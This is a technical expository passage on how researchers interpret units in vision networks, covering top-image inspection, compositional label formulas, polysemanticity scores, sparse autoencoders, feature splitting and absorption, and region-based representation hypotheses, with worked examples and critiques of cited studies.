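Researchers have automated this inspection. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, receives the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate a unit most strongly, with heatmaps of where the unit is active. It then classifies the unit as polysemantic or not. The method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first sorts the images that activate a unit most strongly into clusters, then looks for a separate description of each cluster.

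Looking at too few images can miss one of a unit's meanings. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of a unit's strong responses, a random sample of 20 strong responses will miss that meaning about 36% of the time (0.95^20). *DUNE* (2026) points out that a larger selection of images includes a broader range of activation strengths and may therefore capture more of a unit's concepts.

Feature visualization starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats this many times. The resulting image can help separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it. If the photographs that activate the unit most all show dogs on grass, for example, a synthesized image with fur and no grass suggests that the unit responds to the dogs.

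The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* warned that even genuine examples can mislead by showing only one "facet" of what a feature represents. Optimization usually produces a single example that activates the unit very strongly. If a unit's activation is 10 for the best possible cat and 9 for the best possible car, optimization may produce only cats. A collection of photographs also contains images that activate the unit moderately, so a researcher can examine the whole range of activations.

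*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions how reliable synthesized images are. One reason for doubt is that they may also be unlike anything the network normally sees. Suppose a unit responds with 5 to dogs and, by an accident of training, with 50 to a very fine checkerboard. No photograph contains the checkerboard, so it never affects the network's outputs, but optimization would tend to find it. The resulting image would show what activates the unit most, but not what the unit does in practice.

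### Weaker activations

Top images and synthesized images both concentrate on a unit's strongest responses. To find out how much this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn by setting its activation to zero, a procedure known as ablation. For every image in ImageNet's validation set, they measured the effect on the network's accuracy and on its classification loss, and combined the two. They then calculated what share of a unit's total effect, ignoring its sign, came from the images that activated the unit most:

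| Images, ranked by activation | Average share, all layers | Average share, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 100 images make up 0.2% of the set. On average, each has about 7.6 times the effect of a typical image, but the remaining images account for more than 98% of the total effect.

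The measure may overstate the importance of weak activations. Because it ignores the sign of each change, tiny changes that help on some images and harm on others add up instead of canceling out. Setting the activation to zero also disturbs the network on every image if the unit is normally somewhat active, and setting it to its average value would disturb it less. Still, a description that fits only the top 100 images leaves much of the unit's behavior unexamined.

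Neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector. What activates neuron 140 also varies with activation strength, but much less, since different kinds of birds activate it to different degrees.

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as

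predicted activation = w₁ × P(snow) + w₂ × P(dog)

where P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. Their method selects up to ten concepts and fits the weights to images from the whole range of activations, so it can include a meaning that is missing from the top images. It does not show whether the concepts belong together. Sled dogs often appear in snow, so part of neuron 136's response to dogs could be a response to a setting. Pictures of the same breeds on grass would help to settle this.

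### Sleek animals and boxy cars

A more general form of this check uses images that lie between the known cases. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, illustrates it with a unit that responds to cats and cars. Suppose someone suggests that the unit really detects sleekness. Snakes and ferrets should then activate it too, just as a kettle should activate a detector for rounded metal. The opposite test uses cats or cars that lack the property. With invented activations, a sleekness unit and a unit that merely combines cats and cars would respond as follows:

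| Image | Sleekness unit | Cat-and-car unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 9 |
| Sports car | 9 | 9 |
| Ferret | 8 | 2 |
| Snake | 8 | 0 |
| Boxy old car | 1 | 8 |

The last three rows distinguish the explanations, while the cat and the sports car, the kind of images that suggested the puzzle, barely do. AISafety.info reports that researchers ran similar experiments on such units and found that only cats and cars activated them, but it does not name the experiments.

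A positive result is strong evidence for a shared property if the new images are varied enough. A response to ferrets alone would be weak evidence, because ferrets look rather like cats, but a response to snakes, dolphins and polished spoons would be much harder to explain without a shared property.

A negative result rules out only the property that the researcher thought of. The unit might instead detect a smooth surface with two bright spots, which could be eyes or headlights, and a snake photographed from above would lack the spots. The researcher could test that idea with dolls or owls, and each failure would make a shared property less likely. But the list of candidate properties has no natural end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model's concepts need not have a natural human description, so the right candidate may be one that nobody would think to test.

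Gradually blending an image of a cat into an image of a car avoids the need to name a property. But the images in the middle don't look much like a cat, a car, or anything else, so a drop in the unit's activation could just reflect their strangeness. Blends between two different cats would be a useful control.

### Formulas made of labels

A program can search a large set of labeled concepts instead of testing one property at a time. Network Dissection matched each unit with the single label that fitted it best. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended this to logical formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT.

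They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Their test images came with labels for every pixel, covering 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colors. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image and counted the unit as active at the 0.5% of positions, across all the images, where its activation was highest. The score of a formula is its intersection over union:

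IoU = positions where the unit is active and the formula is true / positions where at least one of these holds

Suppose a unit is active at 100 positions, and "cat" covers 40 of them and 160 inactive ones. The IoU of "cat" is 40/260, or 0.15. If "car" covers another 40 active positions and another 160 inactive ones, "cat OR car" has an IoU of 80/420, or 0.19, so the search ranks the longer formula higher.

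The search starts with single labels, keeps the ten best, combines each with further labels, and again keeps the ten best. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. One unit that Network Dissection had labeled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

An OR can improve the score even when the new label fits badly. If the label does not overlap with the rest of the formula, adding it raises the IoU whenever

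active positions added / inactive positions added > current IoU

At an IoU of 0.059, the unit needs to be active on only about one in 18 of the label's positions. This is still about 11 times the unit's activation rate across all positions, so the labels in a formula are not arbitrary, but the unit may be inactive on 94% of a concept that appears in its formula.

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units along with their formulas:

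| What the unit detects | Units | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, with labels related in meaning | 50 | 39% |
| One visual idea, with labels not obviously related | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a labeled concept | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | 31% |

The first group included units for towers and for bathrooms. A unit in the third group had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

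The second group shows why an OR formula is not enough to tell whether concepts belong together. On inspection, one unit was found to detect vertical rails. The dataset had no label for these, so the unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a list of unrelated things. A unit that combined three separate detectors, for mattresses, windshields and metal steps, could have received the same formula. The formula uses the available labels to describe where the unit is active, but not what those places have in common.

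Judging by the words alone would have classed 68 of the 128 units (53%) as polysemantic, instead of 31%. Even the lower figure depends on what the inspectors noticed. They may have missed some shared properties, and in a few sets of images they may also have seen a common theme that the network does not represent.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to alter images. One unit that supported the scene "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake, so Mu and Andreas considered it peculiar to the one they had studied. Another unit, which detected water that is not blue, supported "swimming hole", and coloring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many networks. They suggested that such consistent errors reflect biases in the training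 data. Chance collisions should differ from network to network, so the igloo error looks more like a collision than the water error does. This is weak evidence, though, because igloos and clean rooms are both mostly white.

### Better searches and missing labels

The search can miss the best formula because it keeps only ten labels after the first round, and two labels that are useful only in combination may both be dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length and form. It calculates an upper limit on the score each partial formula could reach when extended, and skips those that could not lead to the best one. When concepts overlapped, as "car" and "wheel" do, 10–40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available.

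A better search still couldn't express "vertical rails", because it can't supply a label that the dataset lacks. Detailed labels also take a lot of work to produce. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method needs images with segmentation masks, which mark the exact region of each concept.

Existing labels may not match the network's own divisions either. Earlier methods used all the images together to find one direction per concept. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) studied six vision networks. They found a separate direction for each image, the one that best distinguished the concept from the background in that image, then clustered these directions. A single label such as "car" could split into nearby cars and distant cars, while the directions for cars, buses and trucks partly overlapped.

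Both patterns can lead to wrong conclusions about a unit. A unit that responds to "car OR bus OR truck" may detect one thing that the dataset splits into three labels, while a unit labeled "car" may respond to two kinds of image that the network otherwise keeps apart. Mu and Andreas cautioned against treating the absence of a formula as proof that a network does not represent a concept.

### The polysemanticity index

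Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity without relying on someone's impression of the images. They applied their index to the last two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using pictures from Tiny-ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations and used CLIP to convert each patch into a list of 512 numbers. They then calculated three scores:

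- *Separation (S)* measures how clearly the patches form clusters. A program divides them into two to five clusters and calculates (b − a)/max(a, b) for each patch, where a is its average distance from the other patches in its cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. S is the highest average that any number of clusters achieves, or zero if none is positive.
- *Class alignment (Q)* measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is the normalized mutual information, 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where I is the information that the clusters and classes share, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings.
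- *Distinctness (D)* measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap between the best and second-best match among 1,602 short text descriptions, averaged over the clusters.

Scores like these can be well above zero by chance. If the 50 patches come from 50 different classes, any division into two equal clusters has a Q of 0.30, even though the classes are unrelated to the clusters. Gupta and Kumar therefore compared each score with a null distribution of 20 randomized versions. They shuffled the cluster assignments for Q, used unrelated or shuffled text for D, and rotated the lists of numbers from CLIP for S.

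The index is the product of three scores, each converted to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Here z is the number of standard deviations the score lies above the average of its null distribution. A unit at chance level on every score gets 0.5³, or 0.125, and a unit two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68.

The index separated real units from randomized data very well. A randomly chosen real unit scored higher than a randomized one 98.7% of the time in the last stage and 94.0% of the time in the stage before. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the last stage, but this conflicts with its table and its introduction.)

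However, the rotations used to produce the null distribution for S leave all the distances between patches unchanged, so they should leave S unchanged too, apart from small differences in how the program forms clusters. The calibrated value should then be close to 0.5 for every unit. Yet S alone reportedly separated real units from randomized ones perfectly in the last stage. Either the procedure differed from the published description, or the result reflects something other than clustering.

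A deeper problem is that the index does not test whether the clusters are unrelated. For example, a window detector's top patches might show buses and houses. These patches would form two clear clusters that match two classes, and CLIP could easily name both. All three scores could be high even though the unit detects only windows. D does not help, because it compares each cluster with the text descriptions, not with the other clusters.

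One of Gupta and Kumar's main findings was that units in the last stage scored higher than units in the stage before, and they concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. But high-scoring units in the earlier stage responded to features like fur, stripes and arches, while those in the last stage responded to object parts like dog faces and car wheels. Object parts match class labels and have obvious names, so Q and D could rise with depth even if the number of unrelated meanings did not.

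The rankings were also sensitive to the number of patches and the choice of text encoder. With 40 patches instead of 50, the correlation with the original ranking was only about 0.42, and with ten patches it was 0.21. Changing the text encoder gave D scores that correlated with the originals at 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters affect the units' responses by replacing the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring units from the last stage. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the unit's typical range. A patch from an unrelated unit lowered it. Putting the matching patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position. These results are good evidence that the content of the patch drives the response.

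But a patch from the unit's other cluster also lowered the activation. This is surprising because the patch was among the unit's 50 strongest, and a unit with two meanings should respond to either. The new patch may not have fitted its surroundings, for example if a piece of foliage replaced part of a column. Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that patches from the two clusters have different effects in a given picture, but not that the clusters are unrelated.

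### The red eye of the Bronzed Cowbird

All these methods give one result for a unit across a whole collection of images. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) suggested in *QPM* that the result can change with the classes being compared. A feature may be "locally monosemantic", with one meaning among similar classes but several across the full dataset.

Feature reuse is easy to examine in one model because its last step is simple. The model distinguishes 200 bird species with 50 features. It assigns exactly five features to each species and adds their values to get the species' score, with no other weights or constants. Each feature is therefore used for 20 species on average. The model classified 85.1% of test images correctly, compared with 86.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with 2,048 features.

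The Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird share four features, and the Bronzed Cowbird's fifth feature responds to its red eye. Suppose the model scores each species by counting how many of its five features are present. If the red-eye feature responds by mistake to a gull that shares no features with the Bronzed Cowbird, the gull scores 5 and the Bronzed Cowbird scores 1, so the model still picks the gull. If it responds by mistake to a Shiny Cowbird, both cowbirds score 5 and the model can't choose between them. Training therefore creates strong pressure to remove the second mistake and little pressure to remove the first.

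To test this, Norrenbrock and colleagues used human annotations of which images show a red eye:

r = (average activation with a red eye − average activation without) / overall average activation

The first comparison used only species that share at least four features with the Bronzed Cowbird, which left the two cowbirds. For these, the feature's activation was higher when a red eye was present, by almost four times its overall average, measured from the feature's lowest value. Less and less similar species were then added until all 200 were included, and the difference shrank because the feature also detected other things in the added species.

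Norrenbrock and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns one feature. The cowbird comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model needs this feature to tell the two species apart. The feature therefore has to be more active for the Bronzed Cowbird whatever it detects, and nearly all the red eyes in that comparison presumably belong to Bronzed Cowbirds. The example images are better evidence. In them, the feature's activation was concentrated around the eye, and the model could mistake a Bronzed Cowbird for a Shiny Cowbird when the red eye was not visible.

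The decline among distant species also has two possible causes. The feature may respond to unrelated things, as Norrenbrock and colleagues concluded, or it may fail to respond to the red eyes of other birds. A detector for "red eye on a dark head" would have a single meaning and still score poorly across all 200 species, because the annotation "red eye" also covers birds without dark heads. Testing the feature on pictures of Bronzed Cowbirds with recolored eyes, and of pale birds with red eyes, would help distinguish the two causes.

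## What sparse decomposition reveals

When a unit stores several features, a researcher has to work out which of its responses belong together. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the features before that step. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations without class labels. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction that stays fixed after training and an activation that varies from image to image.

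### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

Let v be the list of activations that a layer produces for an image or a patch. The autoencoder processes it in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a provisional value for every latent, p = W_encᵀ(v − b), where b is a learned list of constants.
2. The *sparsity rule* sets most of these values to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, removes the negative ones, while TopK keeps only the K largest. What remains is z, the list of the latents' activations.
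3. The *decoder* multiplies each latent's direction d_j by its activation and adds up the results: v̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j.

With the ReLU rule, training minimizes

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. The penalty also weakens the latents that stay active. If a latent has a unit-length direction that exactly matches a feature of strength 1, and its activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders don't need the penalty because K already limits the number of active latents. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a crowded image can use more latents than a plain one.

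An autoencoder can separate the dog, car and mushroom features that the invented layer stored in two units. Suppose its encoder and decoder both use that layer's three feature directions, with b = 0. Its latents then have the same values as the toy model's readings, so a dog activates only the dog latent, and the decoder returns the original activations. Dogs and cars activate different latents, even though the layer's second unit gives 0.5 for both.

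A sparse autoencoder could help explain why one unit supports distant classes, such as "tabby cat" and "sports car". If it finds one latent for cat faces and another for car fronts, and each supports only related classes, the network probably packed unrelated features into one unit. If a single coherent latent, perhaps for shiny curved surfaces, still supports both classes, the reuse looks compositional. Autoencoders can find features that are not apparent from individual units. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found features that researchers had predicted but not seen.

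### Scoring units and latents in CLIP

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared CLIP's units with the latents of autoencoders trained on its activations for ImageNet. They defined a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a unit or latent resemble each other:

score = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

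Both sums cover all pairs of different images n and m. The similarity s_nm is the cosine between DINOv2's activations for the two images, and a_n is the activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that could not produce the reported scores, some of which reach 1.00.)

Suppose two images of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and an image of a ruler has a similarity of 0 to both. A latent with activations of 1 on each parrot and 0.1 on the ruler scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If its activation on the ruler is also 1, it scores 0.8/3, or 0.27.

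Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary learns to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

| Dictionary | Latents per unit | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP's own units) | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK | 1 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
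| Matryoshka | 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Even with only one latent per unit, about 90% of the Matryoshka latents scored higher than the original units, so the improvement does not require a larger dictionary. Stricter sparsity raised the average score further, from 0.07 with 50 active latents to 0.37 with one, but the share of variation the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 75% to 31%.

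Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgment by showing people the top 16 images for each of two units or latents and asking which set had images that looked more alike and focused on the same thing. People's choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The table's comparison of units with latents is less informative than it looks, because a unit is somewhat active on almost every image, while a latent is usually at zero. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show parrots, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two parrots and 0 between all other pairs. A latent with an activation of 1 on parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.8. A unit with an activation of 1 on parrots and 0.5 elsewhere also ranks all the parrots first, but scores about 0.0003. CLIP's best and worst units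 both scored 0.01, which is probably just the average similarity of two ImageNet pictures. When similarity was measured with another version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, the units averaged 0.48, again with very little variation, and the latents averaged at most 0.62. A fairer comparison would first set all but each unit's strongest activations to zero.

The score also favors narrow latents over broad ones. A latent for yellow would respond to school buses and lady's slippers, which may not be similar according to DINOv2, so it could score as low as a latent for two unrelated things. Pach and colleagues' results on photographs of plants and animals are consistent with this. The first three latents of a Matryoshka dictionary, which must cover all the images alone, averaged 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and largest group. A high score is therefore good evidence that a latent is specific,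 but a low score could reflect either compositional reuse or packing.

### Aircraft parts and aircraft families

In a classifier, researchers can directly measure a latent's effect on class scores. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt network that recognizes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's final stage produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in an image. An autoencoder with 8,192 latents processed each position separately, so the same latent could activate at any position in any image.

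Sharma selected eight latents with recognizable patterns and examined the 50 patches that activated each one most. Six of them were:

| Main pattern | Most common family among the top 50 patches |
|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330, 36% |
| Windows of commercial airliners | Boeing 737, 78% |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82, 98% |
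| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut | Dash 8, 100% |

Some latents recur across families, while others appear to represent a part of one particular aircraft. None was perfectly monosemantic. The landing gear latents, for example, sometimes responded to nearby parts of the engine or fuselage.

Blurring the patch that activated a latent and the patches around it lowered the correct class score by an average of 4.5 points and changed the network's answer in 22% of cases. Blurring a random area of similar size lowered the score by an average of 1.1 points and changed the answer in 4.5% of cases. But setting the latent to zero at all 49 positions lowered the score by only 0.1 points and never changed the answer. Sharma concluded that the evidence for a class is spread over many latents and positions. Blurring also removes everything else in the area, so its larger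 effect does not measure the importance of one latent.

These measurements concern only the correct class. Testing reuse would require switching off the airliner window latent and checking whether the scores of several airliner families fall. Even that test would not show whether distant classes reuse the same features, because aircraft families are too closely related.

### One dictionary for three models

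Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary on three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each network had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared the same 6,144 latents. At each step, the method encoded the activations of one randomly chosen network and used the resulting list z to reconstruct the activations of all three:

loss = Σ_j ‖A_j − z D_j‖

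Here A_j contains network j's activations for the same images, and D_j contains its decoder directions. A latent useful for only one network would contribute little to the other networks' reconstructions.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the networks used each latent by calculating the entropy of its activity across them, scaled so that equal use gives 1. A latent active 100 times in each of two networks and never in the third has an entropy of 0.63. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1, and a second group was near 0.6.

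The three networks could activate a latent equally often but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often all three activated it on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened 50–80% of the time. The latents that the networks activated together most often also tended to contribute most to the reconstructions.

Some of these latents were used for a wide range of classes. One responded to yellow, another to the open jaws of animals, and another to bolts in metal or rubber. Chance collisions would be unlikely to produce the same mixture in three networks with different training, so such latents are good candidates for compositional reuse. But a correlation in the photographs could also produce the same mixture in all three. Some of the images synthesized to activate a latent that responded to brown grass also contained birds.

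Joint training also favors latents that several networks can use, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledged. When they matched the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained separately on each network, only 23% of the latents for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the third network had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, though no latent in a random baseline did. The shared latents are not arbitrary, but many depend on how the researchers trained the dictionary.

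### The cost of a red square

The sparsity rule can hide compositional reuse even when the network has perfectly separate features. Suppose that a layer has two units. The first gives 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second gives 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A red square therefore has the activations (1, 1). Two dictionaries, each with four latents whose directions have length 1, can reconstruct every picture exactly:

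| | Reusable parts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Red, blue, square, circle | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Active latents for a red square | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on activations favors the combinations, because 1.41 is less than 2. A TopK rule with K = 1 also favors them, since the first dictionary could then represent the color or the shape, but not both. A researcher who found a "red square" latent and a "red circle" latent might conclude that the network does not reuse red, even though one of the network's two units only distinguishes red from blue.

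The size of the dictionary also affects how much reuse appears. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 latents if each color and each shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does. A dictionary of 20 latents has no room for all the combinations, so enlarging it to 100 could make reuse seem to disappear even though the network has not changed.

A dictionary that is too small can have the opposite problem, merging separate features into one latent. Suppose cats and cars are equally common and their directions have a cosine of 0.2, but they share one latent. If the latent points in the cat direction, it reconstructs cats perfectly and leaves a squared error of 0.96 for cars. If it points halfway between the two directions, it leaves an error of 0.4 for each, or 0.8 in total. Without a penalty on activations, training would favor the mixed latent, which would look polysemantic even though the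 network keeps cats and cars fairly distinct.

In a large, very sparse dictionary, a latent that has the same meaning across many distant classes is fairly strong evidence of reuse, because the sparsity rule tends to replace such latents with narrower ones. For the same reason, finding only class-specific latents is much weaker evidence against reuse.

An autoencoder latent for a combination may sometimes be correct. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP stores information about whole objects beyond their separate colors and shapes, so "red square" may be a feature in its own right. The additive model can be used to check this. If the activations for a red square equal the sum of the shifts for red and for square, the combination latent adds nothing to the two parts.

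Matryoshka training may also help. If the first 20 latents have to reconstruct all 100 colored shapes by themselves, training strongly favors representing colors and shapes separately. However, Pach and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries usually reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary dictionaries of the same size.

### Splitting and absorption

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines two related effects by the sets of inputs that activate each latent. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary divides a broad latent's inputs among several narrower ones, with little overlap because inputs that activate several latents at once reduce sparsity. In *feature absorption*, a general latent stops responding to some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent responds to them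 instead.

For a network that represents windows in a single direction, the possible results are:

| Dictionary | Bus window | House window | Streetcar window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | Window | Window | Window |
| After splitting | Bus window | House window | Streetcar window |
| After absorption | Window | Window | Streetcar |

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks coherent, since all its top images show windows. But switching it off would not affect "streetcar", which could mislead a researcher into thinking that the class does not depend on windows. The "streetcar" latent's direction would have to contain the missing window component, so comparing the two latents' directions could reveal it.

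The direction of a composed latent, such as "red square", is a sum of other features' directions. Composition can cause splitting, in which "red" divides into "red square" and "red circle", or absorption, in which a general "red" latent remains but does not activate on squares. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating a set of latents, rather than a single one, as the unit of meaning. The "red" and "square" latents would then represent red squares by activating together, without a separate "red square" latent.

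A TopK rule keeps only the K strongest latents, so a latent with a positive provisional value can still be set to zero. A latent for red might therefore be active for a red ball on a plain background but not for the same ball in a crowded room, even though the network's own red direction is equally active in both.

Much of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from language models. Zhang and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with observing splitting and Chanin and colleagues (2024) with observing absorption, and they illustrate their theory with synthetic data. The evidence from vision models is more suggestive than conclusive. Sharma found separate landing gear latents for the Boeing 737 and the Dash 8, which splitting or composition would produce. Either would also produce the separate window latents for airliners and business jets, although those windows may also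 look different. Sharma would have had to show that a smaller dictionary has one landing gear latent for both families to demonstrate splitting, while demonstrating absorption would require a general landing gear latent that fails to respond to one of them.

Pach and colleagues found that in a dictionary of 12,288 latents, only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared any of their top 16 images. This rules out large numbers of near-copies, but not the splitting of one feature into several latents, since those latents also have different top images.

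### Many dictionaries for the same activations

The two dictionaries for colored shapes fit the activations equally well, so the data do not determine a unique answer. This problem is called non-identifiability. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activations well without containing the features the network uses. The sparsity rule provides a way to choose between dictionaries, but its criterion is unrelated to how the network uses the features.

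Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) report in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size, starting weights or training schedule can produce very different latents with similar reconstruction errors. They add that automatic interpretability ratings may not reveal this instability, because even random dictionaries can receive similar ratings.

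Rocchi and colleagues proposed using human-labeled concepts as partial anchors. A concept bottleneck model learns a direction for each concept, and they then check whether a weighted sum of a few of the autoencoder's directions, with no negative weights, can reproduce that direction. The directions that such sums can produce form a "concept cone". The researchers found that agreement with the labeled concepts was best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

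This check is useful, but a dictionary can pass it without having a reusable latent. In the example above, adding the directions for "red square" and "red circle" cancels the shapes and leaves pure red, so red lies inside the cone of the dictionary that has no red latent. The number of latents needed is a clue, because "red" needs one latent from the first dictionary and two from the second.

Archetypal autoencoders address instability more directly by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Fel and colleagues used this method for their 32,000-concept dictionary of DINOv2. They grouped the activations from 1.4 million images into 128,000 clusters and built each direction from the cluster averages. With about eight active latents per patch, the dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation.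 The researchers report that the constraint makes dictionaries reproducible and keeps latents close to real activations.

Reproducible latents are easier to study, but the constraint does not determine whether they are parts or combinations. In the colored-shapes example, "red square" is a real activation, and "red" is the average of a red square and a red circle, so a dictionary of combinations and a dictionary of parts both satisfy the constraint. Repeated training runs could produce the same combinations simply because they all optimize for sparsity.

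### Regions instead of directions

A more basic objection is that features may not be directions at all. Fel and colleagues began with the usual assumption that a model stores many features in nearly perpendicular directions and uses only a few at a time. Their dictionary only partly fit this assumption. The concepts important for each task pointed in similar directions, and three latents that encoded position were active on unusually many patches. Some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions and appear to be two ends of one property, like red and blue in the example above.

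They proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis as an alternative. Each kind of property has its own region, whose corners are landmarks. A patch has a position in each of a few regions, and its activations are the sum of these positions:

x = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij a_ij, where z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1 for each region i

Here a_ij is landmark j of region i, and z_ij is its share. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colors and "fluffy" among textures. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each region. For example, if one region runs from white at (0, 0) to brown at (1, 0), and another from near at (0, 0) to far at (0, 1), their sum is a square. The point (0.7, 0.2) is 70% of the way to brown and 20% of the way to far.

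Attention in a transformer gives a reason to expect this. Each attention head takes a weighted average of lists called values, one for each patch, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the region whose corners are those values. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads. But the layer computes the values from the current image, so this argument alone does not show that all images share fixed landmarks. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training may create fixed landmarks, because it compares patches and images with two sets of about 128,000 prototypes.

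They reported three pieces of evidence:

- *Paths between patches.* A straight line between the activations of two patches soon moved away from all real activations, while a path through neighboring patches stayed close to them.
- *Reconstruction from a few landmarks.* About ten landmarks per image reconstructed its patches at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did.
- *Groups of landmarks.* Landmarks formed groups that tended to be active together, as they should if each group belongs to one region.

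The first result is weaker support than it seems. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The hypothesis can explain the result only if real activations fill part of the sum, for instance because different images use different regions. The second comparison is uneven because the ten landmarks are chosen to describe a single image, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to work for every image. Fel and colleagues called the results compatible evidence rather than proof.

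Researchers can test the hypothesis by steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. If a concept is a direction, moving further along it should keep strengthening the concept, whereas if it is a landmark, the effect should peak when the activations reach it and fall as they move past. Fel and colleagues cite several reports that the effects of steering level off or reverse. Leveling off alone does not distinguish the two views, because the output can reach a point where it could hardly be more about the concept. For example, when Pach and colleagues increased a "pencil" latent in a model that was writing a love poem about a white image, the output eventually mentioned nothing but pencils. A reversal would be stronger evidence for landmarks, though pushing activations far outside their normal range might also disrupt the model in other ways.

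If features were landmarks, two classes would share a feature when both were close to the same landmark in one region, however far apart they were in the others. School buses and yellow lady's slippers could share "yellow" in the color region and nothing else. A single direction might not reveal this compositional reuse. Suppose a region has landmarks for windows at (2, 0), wheels at (2, 2) and grass at (0, 1). A latent that measures only the first coordinate gives 2 for both windows and wheels, so it looks polysemantic even though the two landmarks are well separated.

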